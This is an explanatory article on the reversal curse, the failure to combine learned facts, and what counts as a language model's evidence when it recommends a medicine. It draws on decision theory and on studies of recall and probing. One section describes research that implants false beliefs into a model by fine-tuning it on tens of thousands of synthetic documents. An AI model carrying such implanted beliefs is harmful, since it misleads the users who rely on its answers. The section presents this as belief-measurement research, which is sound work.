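# The reversal curse, uncombined facts and what counts as a language model's evidence

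## The question of what evidence a model has when it chooses

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and people now ask them for advice on matters where a bad answer can do harm, such as which medicine to take. Like a doctor, a model often has to recommend something without knowing how things will turn out. A fair judgement of the recommendation therefore depends on the adviser's evidence, which is the information that makes a choice reasonable or unreasonable when the chooser cannot know the outcome.

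It is hard to say what information a language model had when it chose. A model can learn a fact in training and then fail to use it, and researchers have studied two forms of this failure closely. In the reversal curse, a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B. A model may also learn two facts separately and fail to combine them when a question needs both. In both cases, the model learned something that its answer does not reflect, and it is unclear whether to count what it learned as evidence it had.

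### Two ways of judging a choice

We can use consequences to judge a choice in two ways. An objective judgement depends on what actually happens, so the right option is whichever one turns out best. An expected-value judgement takes into account all the possible outcomes and how probable each was at the time of the choice.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard illustration of the difference in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through it. Jill, a doctor, has a patient, John, with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

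Objectively, Jill ought to prescribe the cure, whichever drug that is. But she cannot follow this advice, and most people would blame her for prescribing B even if B happened to be the cure. Drug A is the reasonable choice, even though it is the only one of the three that she can be sure is not the best. The rule "pick the option most likely to be best" is therefore wrong too.

Expected value gives the right answer here. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The encyclopedia assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death, and it assumes that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug A has an expected value of 90 if the partial cure is certain.

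The result of this sum depends largely on the probabilities, which depend on whose information we use. Suppose that Jill once read a journal article which makes it 99% likely that B is the cure. Given that information, B's expected value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−100) = 98, and A is no longer the best choice. If Jill remembers the article, we can simply use 98. If she read it years ago and can't recall it, the expected value is 98 if we count the article and 0 if we don't, and we can't decide between them by arithmetic alone. An expected-value judgement therefore also needs a rule for whose information, and which part of it, determines the probabilities.

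Philosophers have several candidates for that rule. One can judge a choice by what the chooser believes, by what the chooser's evidence supports, by the evidence that was available to the chooser, or by what the person judging knows. The first two standards differ when someone believes more or less than the evidence warrants. Some philosophers hold that only one of these standards gives the real meaning of "ought", while others accept several. Choosing evidence over belief does not settle Jill's case, because the dispute is about whether her evidence includes the forgotten article.

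The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, gives two examples. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that the meat is rotten, though he easily could have. His son Don feeds rotten meat to his little sister and doesn't know enough about food to realise that it could make her ill. If only the consequences a person actually foresaw count, neither did wrong, but if foreseeable consequences count, Bob did wrong and Don did not. A model that learned a fact and failed to use it resembles neither of them very closely. It had the information in some form, which Don did not, but it may not have been able to use that information by paying more attention, as Bob could have.

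Jackson tied the judgement to what the agent can use. He argues that a guide to action must "in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind", and that we have to act on "what is available to us at the time". *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes and criticises these passages. Jackson's standard rules out what other people know and what the agent will find out later, but it does not settle whether an article somewhere in Jill's memory counts. He also does not require conscious deliberation, since a person who acts spontaneously still acts on beliefs without reviewing them. So we cannot tell what information a chooser had just from the fact that it did not spell out its reasons.

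The same difficulty occurs in ordinary human memory. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe two people stuck on a crossword that calls for an English word ending in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, and both would say yes if asked whether it is an English word with that ending, but only one fills in the blanks. In Elga and Rayo's account, both possess the information, but only one can access it for solving the puzzle. Language models show the same pattern, and experimenters can measure it because they can choose what a model reads and what it has to answer.

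### Weights and prompt

A language model learns by predicting the next word. During training it works through an enormous quantity of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program then compares this prediction with the word that does come next and computes a penalty, which engineers call the loss:

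loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

The loss is close to zero when the model gave the actual word a probability near 1, and large when it gave that word almost no chance. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to lower the loss. Whatever the model learns about the world is stored in these weights, but not as a list of sentences that anyone could search for a particular fact. Developers usually follow this stage with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts.

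This kind of learning optimises for likely text, and true beliefs are at best a by-product. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) note in *The Reversal Curse* that models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true. The loss also does not depend on how the model arrived at a word. A model that worked out an answer gets the same score as one that memorised it if both give the answer the same probability.

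The prompt is the text a model responds to, such as a user's question and any attached documents. Answering a prompt ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights. A fact in an answer can therefore come from either the prompt or the weights. If the fact is only in the weights, the prompt has to cue the model to recall it.

Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the model can write down a fact stored in its weights and then use it as if it had been in the prompt. A model that answers immediately has no such text, so it can combine facts only within the computation that produces the answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

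### Two ways to miss a learned fact

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when Berglund and colleagues asked it who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it could not name him. They suspected that its training texts mentioned the actor before the mother far more often than the reverse, and controlled experiments with invented people confirmed the general effect. Later models have probably learned the mother-to-son version directly, because discussion of the study spread it across the internet, as the online school Zero To Mastery notes in its *Exercise* on the subject.

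The reversal curse affects facts stored in a model's weights. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no trouble inferring "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so the curse does not come from an inability to make the inference.

"A is B" is a shorthand that can mislead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes the setup more carefully. Training presents a fact that relates A to B, and the test asks for A using the proper inverse of that relation, as "child of" is the inverse of "mother of". Merely swapping the two names can produce a sentence that does not follow. For example, "every aspirin is a painkiller" does not imply "every painkiller is an aspirin", and a model that declines to assert the second sentence has made no mistake.

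A different kind of failure occurs when a model can recall two facts separately but can't combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, including that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could answer questions about either fact by itself. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires using both facts in sequence. Hay, who links the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. Models that wrote out a chain of thought generally got such questions right, but models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance.

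Answering such a question correctly is an example of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, emphasizes that the model must do real reasoning to reach the conclusion but writes none of it out.

Whether a model can combine two facts depends on the model, on how it learned them and on the form of the prompt, so the Russ example doesn't show a fixed limit. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions about real-world facts with no written reasoning, though with a run of filler numbers after each question, compared with 9.7% for the much older GPT-4. Citing the reversal curse or two-hop failure in general therefore can't settle what evidence a particular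 model had.

### One bad recommendation, three questions

Suppose a model recommends a medicine to a patient, although it learned in training that the same medicine, under another name, is dangerous for people with that patient's condition. When we judge the recommendation, should we count what the model learned about the danger as part of its evidence?

Either failure could lie behind such a case. Perhaps the training texts always gave the chemical name first and the brand name after it, and the patient asked about the brand. Or perhaps the model could state, if asked, which chemical the brand contains, and could also state the danger of that chemical, and did not join the two while it was composing its advice. Three separate questions help to tell such histories apart:

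- Is the fact stored? A stored fact is one that training left in the weights in some form, and correct recall under at least one kind of prompt shows that it is there.
- Can the model reach it now? An accessible fact is a stored fact that the model can use in the situation in which it is choosing.
- Did the model draw the conclusion? It may have been able to use each of the facts it needed and still not have taken the step from them to "this patient should not have this medicine".

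When a model like GPT-5 or Gemini 3 gives a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, though people often draw that conclusion. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this inference is wrong. The study gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, to see whether they could supply it, and then asked about the same fact in other wordings and in the reverse direction. By the passage test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts reliably across the other questions.

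The storage question is complicated because a model may not hold a fact as a single thing. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models whose training had removed the reversal curse. They found little sign that these models held one representation of a fact that served both directions. The measurements fitted two separate entries better, one for each direction. If that holds more widely, a model that can go from the chemical name to the brand name may have nothing in its weights that leads from the brand name to the chemical name. The fact still counts as stored, since the model can recall it under one kind of prompt, but that is little evidence of whether the model can recall it from the prompt that the patient typed.

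What a model can access depends on the situation. A model that can produce a warning after a page of reasoning may be unable to do so when it has to answer in one word. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models held but could not recall directly, and they compare the effect to a word on the tip of the tongue. Because a chain of thought can both retrieve a fact and draw a conclusion from it, we can't tell from an improved answer alone whether the model had previously failed to retrieve the fact or to draw the conclusion.

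Drawing the conclusion is a separate matter, because a chooser can have information that implies an answer without having worked the answer out. Elga and Rayo imagine that Dr Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb goes off, and that a note with the solution is within reach. The solution follows from logic alone, so a perfect reasoner would have no use for the note. It is plainly reasonable for Watson to look at it, but a standard that credits a chooser with everything its information implies cannot explain why.

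Correct answers need as much caution in interpreting as wrong ones, because a model may have memorised the answer to a two-hop question from a text that stated it outright. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model could also fail to produce "B is A" despite having inferred it, since its training rewards likely text.

### What hangs on the answer

If the model's evidence included the danger, the recommendation was a poor choice, as it would be if Jill prescribed drug A with the article open on her desk. If it did not, the recommendation may have been reasonable given what the model had, however badly the patient did. One reason to count the danger as evidence is that the model did learn of it, and forgetting a warning is little excuse for a doctor. A reason not to is that a model cannot act on a fact it cannot access, just as Jill cannot act on which drug is the cure when she does not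 know.

One can judge whether an option was reasonable, given an aim and a body of information, without deciding what kind of thing chose it or whether a model can deserve blame. Some of the responsibility may also lie with people. If a clinic knows that a model catches such dangers only when it reasons first, but uses software that makes it answer at once, then the clinic also made a choice, and it had this evidence when it did.

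The right fix also depends on why the model made a bad recommendation. A model that never learned of the danger needs more or better training text. For facts that a model has learned but cannot recall, Calderon and colleagues look to later stages of training and to reasoning when the model answers. A developer who assumes that every bad recommendation comes from ignorance may keep adding warnings that the model has already learned.

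## Checking that the model learned the fact

The opposite mistake is to blame a model for failing to use a fact it never learned. If the model never learned of the medicine's danger, its bad recommendation isn't evidence of whether it can connect a brand name with a chemical. Anyone who says that a model failed to use a fact, or to combine two facts, must first show that it had learned them.

### How to run the check

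We start with the prompt that makes recall easiest, one that closely follows the training text. If the text read "Patients with kidney disease should not take", followed by the name of the chemical, we give the model the quoted words and see whether it supplies the name. The order matters because of the reversal curse, and Berglund and colleagues likewise tested their models in both the original and the reverse order.

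A model that passes may have memorised only a string of words, so the next step is to ask about the fact in different words. We also need to ask each question several times, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single answer may be right or wrong by chance. Calderon and colleagues took eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of two prompts that included the original passage. They did not let the model reason first in this test, because reasoning can produce a correct answer that isn't stored in the weights. To count as knowing the fact, a model had to pass four further questions, two in each direction.

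A correct answer is weak evidence that a model learned a fact if a guess would often be correct too. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li built a set of invented biographies in which 13.7% of the employers have their headquarters in New York. A model that always answers "New York" gets about one work city in seven right without having learned about any of the people. Repeating the question does not reveal this, because the model will be right every time about the people who do work there. Testing many facts of the same kind does, if the model's score is compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

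Researchers who can see the probabilities a model gives to different answers can make a finer comparison. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and measure how often the correct one scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

K is 1 if the correct answer always scores higher than the wrong ones, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The wrong answers must be the same type of thing as the correct answer. Ranking Paris above London as the capital of France is some evidence of knowledge, but almost any model would rank Paris above a string of punctuation marks.

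### Storing a fact and extracting it

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can reproduce its training text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer simple questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They then asked the same questions about the other half. The models had read these people's biographies but had never seen a question about them.

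The results depended on how varied the biographies were:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had learned the text. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, they predicted the first token of that fact with more than 99% accuracy. When answering questions, they did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. Training a model five times as large for 1,350 passes through the text did not help.

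To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small programs trained to read a piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In the models that had seen one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing, until it reached the words immediately before the employer's name. There its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. These models had apparently linked the employer to the facts that came before it in the biography, so they couldn't recall it when a question gave only the person's name. In the models trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

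Other training texts can also affect whether a model can extract a fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Mixing the questions into training from the start also raised accuracy, to 86.6% even with single biographies. So we cannot work out whether a model can extract a fact just by counting how often the fact appeared in its training data.

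### What later work has found

Wording seems to matter much less in today's large models. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural ones, and found no significant difference in any of 13 models. This may be because the internet states most facts in many ways, like the varied biographies.

Models are still less likely to store and recall rare facts than common ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in the study, and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A warning about a rarely prescribed medicine may well be one of the rare facts.

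Some wrong answers come from a wrong first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions with answers longer than one token, while a random first token lowered accuracy. But the right token also gives away part of the answer, like a hint that the capital of Australia begins with "Can". Sok and colleagues therefore do not treat a corrected error as proof that the model had stored the fact. The models also solved most of these questions when they could reason first, which is better evidence.

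Even a thousand wrong answers do not prove that a fact is absent from a model. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three fairly small models. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it. On average, K was 40% higher when they scored answers with the probe than when they used the model's own output probabilities. But a probe is a separate program, and the model may not be able to use what the probe can read.

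### Why experimenters invent facts

Testing a model on real facts can overstate how well it extracts knowledge from text. If it correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have extracted this from a biography or memorised the answer from a quiz page containing the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting the question from the training data would not rule out memorisation, because the data could still contain a French translation or an ungrammatical version of it.

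Testing with real facts can also make a model look worse than it is. A small model usually hasn't learned a given fact from Wikipedia, so a researcher who assumes it has may mistake a missing fact for a failure to use a stored one. Calderon and colleagues found no sign of storage for 85% of their facts in a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), compared with 23% in the 27-billion version. Ambiguous questions can also lower a model's score, because a grader may reject a good answer. Calderon and colleagues kept only 2,150 of their 5,000 candidate facts, mostly because they dropped a fact if any of its questions was unclear or had several answers.

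A synthetic fact avoids most of these problems. The model cannot have learned it elsewhere, and the experimenter decides how often it appears, in what words and in which order. But models may learn such facts in an unusual way. A model fine-tuned on a few similar sentences may fail for the same reason as the models trained on one biography per person, and might do better with a fact that appeared in thousands of different documents. So a failure with synthetic facts is good evidence about that kind of training, but weaker evidence about everything else the model has learned.

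### How deeply models take up implanted facts

Researchers can also test whether a model does more with a synthetic fact than repeat it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they had another language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

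They then looked for signs of belief in the model's behaviour and its internal computations. For example, they asked a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. In other tests, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

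Models trained on the documents usually applied the claim in these tasks and defended it when challenged, except when it was blatantly false. In a separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not reliably weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the claims in the prompt. This worked for many tasks, but the model often abandoned the claims when challenged. Editing the weights directly did poorly on most tests.

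In one comparison, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were from one another. This made little difference to how well models answered direct questions about the claim, but models trained on varied documents did much better on tasks that required them to apply it. A check that used only direct questions would have missed this difference.

The model was even less consistent about the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law when it solved physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

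Probe results were also mixed. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes on a smaller model to pick out implanted falsehoods. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that the stricter probes may have detected oddities of the synthetic documents rather than the model's disbelief in the claims.

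### Whether correct recall amounts to knowledge or belief

Recalling a fact under one kind of prompt can show that a model has stored it, but it is less clear whether this shows that the model knows it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. The strictest requires a model to believe a true statement and everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. Another requires a justified true belief, and a third requires only that the belief lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters.

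These definitions can give different results for the same model. Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. It therefore failed the strictest test of knowing that platypuses are mammals. It passed the justification test because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals, and it passed the prediction test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

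The strictest definition is a poor way to check for learning. A model with the reversal curse or a model that could not combine two facts would automatically fail it. People would fail it too, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know. If we used this definition, we could never find that a model knew a fact but failed to draw a conclusion from it.

Experts do not agree on a definition of knowledge either. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The most popular definition, belief that comes from aiming at the truth in the right way, had the support of 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, but it is also one of the hardest to test in a model. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists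 said no and 34% said yes. Given this disagreement, reporting which prompts a model answered correctly is more informative than saying that it "knows" the fact.

Belief raises a further difficulty, because many philosophers connect it with action. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Robert Stalnaker's account, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Suppose a model aims to help its patients. If it states the danger of a medicine when asked but regularly recommends the medicine to patients at risk, it does not clearly believe the warning in Stalnaker's sense. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal representations could be more willing to say that the model believes the warning, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that on this view too the representation must play the right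 part in producing behaviour.

They think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs may be that models' answers change from prompt to prompt. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and goals, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. They leave the question open. If the first reply is right, the agent that recites the warning in a test is not the agent that advised the patient and may not share its beliefs. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also reports that the same fact can depend on different weights in different tasks, which is some evidence that recall in one task may not carry over to another.

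## Testing recall in the reverse direction

A model that passes these checks may still fail because of the reversal curse. In the medical example, it might reliably supply the brand name when given the chemical but fail in the other direction. The patient asked about the brand, so recall from brand to chemical needs its own test.

### Facts learned in one order

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that appeared in a model's training data in only one order, so they invented some. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for imaginary celebrities, then paired each name with a description at random. For 30 people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 people appeared in both orders, in case this helped the models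 learn that such facts can be stated either way. The training texts included 30 paraphrases of each fact, or 60 if it appeared in both orders.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it with new questions and half-finished sentences. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had these scores:

| Order in the training texts | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
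|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is partly due to the marking, which required an answer to match the expected text exactly. That is harder for a description than for a name. The marking doesn't explain the 0.0%, because the expected answers there were names. A model that picked one of the 30 names at random would have got about 3% right.

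A model could score zero and still have become slightly more likely to give Daphne Barrington's name after her description, but not likely enough to produce it as an answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training texts. The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a name, so a value closer to zero means the name is more likely.

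In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one, or roughly 1 chance in 35,000 against 1 in 29,000. In another run the figures were −10.87 and −11.15. None of the 12 runs, three for each of four model sizes, showed a statistically significant difference. A test with only 30 names could miss a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 runs the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. The test found no evidence that the models had learned anything in the reverse direction.

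This is odd for a system that learns from human writing. People often state a fact in both directions, sometimes in the same document, so a good learner that has seen "A is B" should expect to see "B is A" too. Berglund and colleagues tried to help the models learn this. They varied the training settings, repeated the experiment with Llama models and enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They acknowledge that some other set-up might succeed.

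Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama models on instructions instead of descriptions, using 1,100 pairs of questions and answers. In one pair, the question was about a favourite childhood book and the answer was "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training texts contained instructions to answer a given question with a given answer. The other version put the answer first, with instructions to give that answer when shown that question. The models also saw the question followed by its answer for 1,000 of the pairs, and were tested on the other 100. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction had put the question first and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute even the 7% to chance, because a model can sometimes guess the right answer by picking one that suits the topic.

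This result extends the problem from facts to rules. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Give a kidney warning when a patient mentions this brand". The warning comes before the brand in that sentence, but in use, the patient mentions the brand before the model can give the warning. If the model learned like these Llama models, it might never give the warning.

### Celebrities and their parents

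The case of Tom Cruise's mother comes from a larger test. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It identified 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers gave it the parent and asked for a child, it succeeded for only 33% of these pairs.

Berglund and colleagues say that this is weaker evidence than their experiments with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which texts GPT-4 learned from, so the difference could reflect how often those texts mention each person first. Some failures may also have been refusals, since many of the parents are obscure and GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid identifying private individuals. To check this, the researchers tested Llama-1 models that had not had such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent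 than the child.

The two percentages are also hard to compare directly. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score in the easier direction on those pairs was 100% by construction. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers asked each question ten times and counted at least one correct answer as a success. They also report 28% for the same task.

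### Inverse search in models trained from scratch

The failure in the experiments with invented people could come from fine-tuning, which teaches a few facts to a model that has already learned a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in a companion paper to their study of invented biographies, again training small models from scratch on the biographies, which each began with the person's name. They then asked the models to identify a person from the details, a task they call inverse search.

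The easiest reverse question gave all six details from a biography and asked only for the person's first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even with five varied and shuffled biographies per person, which had let models answer ordinary questions almost perfectly. Mixing reverse questions about half the people into training did not help with the other half, and neither did larger models and more data. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some details came before the name.

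They also gave GPT-4 sentences from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Most people who know a text by heart would also find the second task harder, so this result is weaker evidence of a peculiarity of language models than the biography results are.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that models of this kind cannot do inverse search unless the training texts contain the reverse order. This fit their results, but later work has found partial exceptions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

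### The same sentence in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues also put the sentence about each invented person in the prompt and asked GPT-3 to reverse it. Given three worked examples, models of all four sizes scored 100%, except for one score of 96.67% from the smallest model.

If the patient pastes in a leaflet that says which brand contains the chemical, the model can use that fact in either direction, but it may be able to use it in only one if the leaflet was only in its training data. Someone judging the recommendation therefore has to find out whether the fact was in the prompt. Showing that the model can reverse such sentences in general is little evidence that it could reverse this one from memory.

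### Recognising an answer and recalling it

People can often pick out a name that they could not have produced unaided. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, looked for the same pattern in six fairly small chat models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then asked about them both in open questions and in multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing would score 25% on the latter. The results for Llama 3 8B were typical:

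| Order in the training texts | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 86.1% | 31.4% |

(The open-question scores measure how many words of the expected answer appeared in the model's reply.)

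When the name came first in the training texts, the model almost never produced the name from the description, but it picked the right name from a list 78.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn that the name and the description refer to the same person but are bad at recalling the name from the description.

The results in the lower half of the table are stranger, because Llama 3 8B could name the person from the description in an open question but did little better than guessing when choosing from four names that included the right one. Giving it the options seemed to make it do worse.

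Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of starting from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and 70% to 100% of these facts had a name as their subject. This works well if the training texts put names first, because the model can take each name in the list, recall its description and see whether it matches. If the texts put descriptions first, the model can recall little from a name. In one example, a model had learned that the composer of an underwater symphony was Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to match the description to one of four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

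This explanation also weakens the conclusion that models have learned the fact in both directions. A model that tries each name in the options never has to recall a name from its description, so its success could come entirely from recall in the trained order.

The same doubt applies to real facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. When the models had to produce the answer, reverse questions were harder than direct ones. With multiple choice, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about as hard as direct ones for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. That is possible, but a list of options also lets a model start from each option and recall the fact in its original direction. The result must also be reconciled with evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues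 that models store the two directions separately.

The patient's question doesn't come with a list of four chemicals, so picking the right one from a list does not show that the model could have named it unaided. It does show that the model has stored the fact in some form. It also suggests that a clinic's software could help by looking up candidate names and putting them in the prompt.

### Where the failure stands now

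Recent models do far better on reverse questions about real facts than GPT-4 did on celebrities' parents. Calderon and colleagues looked at recall of facts that each model had demonstrably stored. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts on direct questions, which ask for the item that comes second in the Wikipedia text, and 74% on reverse questions. Letting it reason first added 12 points for direct questions and 19 for reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two.

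Reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models, but not in the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning and were only told to think step by step. Among the stronger models, 40 to 50% of the facts that a model couldn't reliably recall without reasoning were facts where it failed only the reverse questions, so a test with only direct questions would have missed these failures.

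A small gap between forward and reverse accuracy on real facts may reflect what is on the internet more than how a model learns. Many texts state a well-known fact in each order, so a model that has read both can answer either question without reversing anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model in Calderon and colleagues' study that did no worse on reverse questions. But in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught the same model facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities in one order, and it failed completely on questions in the other order when it answered without reasoning first, even with 16 attempts at each question.

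So the reversal curse still applies to facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data, but it affects common knowledge less than it used to. It may still affect recall of a rarely prescribed medicine, since few texts mention the medicine and they may all name the chemical first. Stronger models have replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so anyone judging a newer model has to rerun the test on it.

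### Reaching the answer by listing candidates

Reasoning can help a model work around the reversal curse without removing it. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 a Bible verse and asked for the one before it. GPT-4 could do this by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because texts of the Bible print numbers both before and after the verses. Sentences in a novel aren't numbered, so GPT-4 had no similar way to find the previous one.

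Without such an index, a model can list possible answers and test each one by recalling the fact in the order it learned it. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on examples of such reasoning written by another model, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The test questions were about 30 invented people who had appeared in the model's training text only with their names first.

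For one question, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It began with Cassidy Hammond and recalled that Hammond was an architect. It went through more than twenty people in this way, including a hoverboard racer and a choreographer, before it came to Dominic Mullins and recalled that he was the diver. It then checked a few more, among them another free-diver, who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and answered correctly. Every step went from a name to a description, as in the training texts.

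The method can fail at two steps. First, the model must produce the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues had made this easier by including exercises in which the model produced a random name from the set of 120. Second, the model must recall the right description for each name. In the Kraken example, it credited the same series of mystery novels to two people without flagging the contradiction, although each description belonged to only one person. Both steps have to succeed, so their success rates multiply. If the right name comes up 60% of the time and the model then recognises it 70% of the time, it finds the answer in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases.

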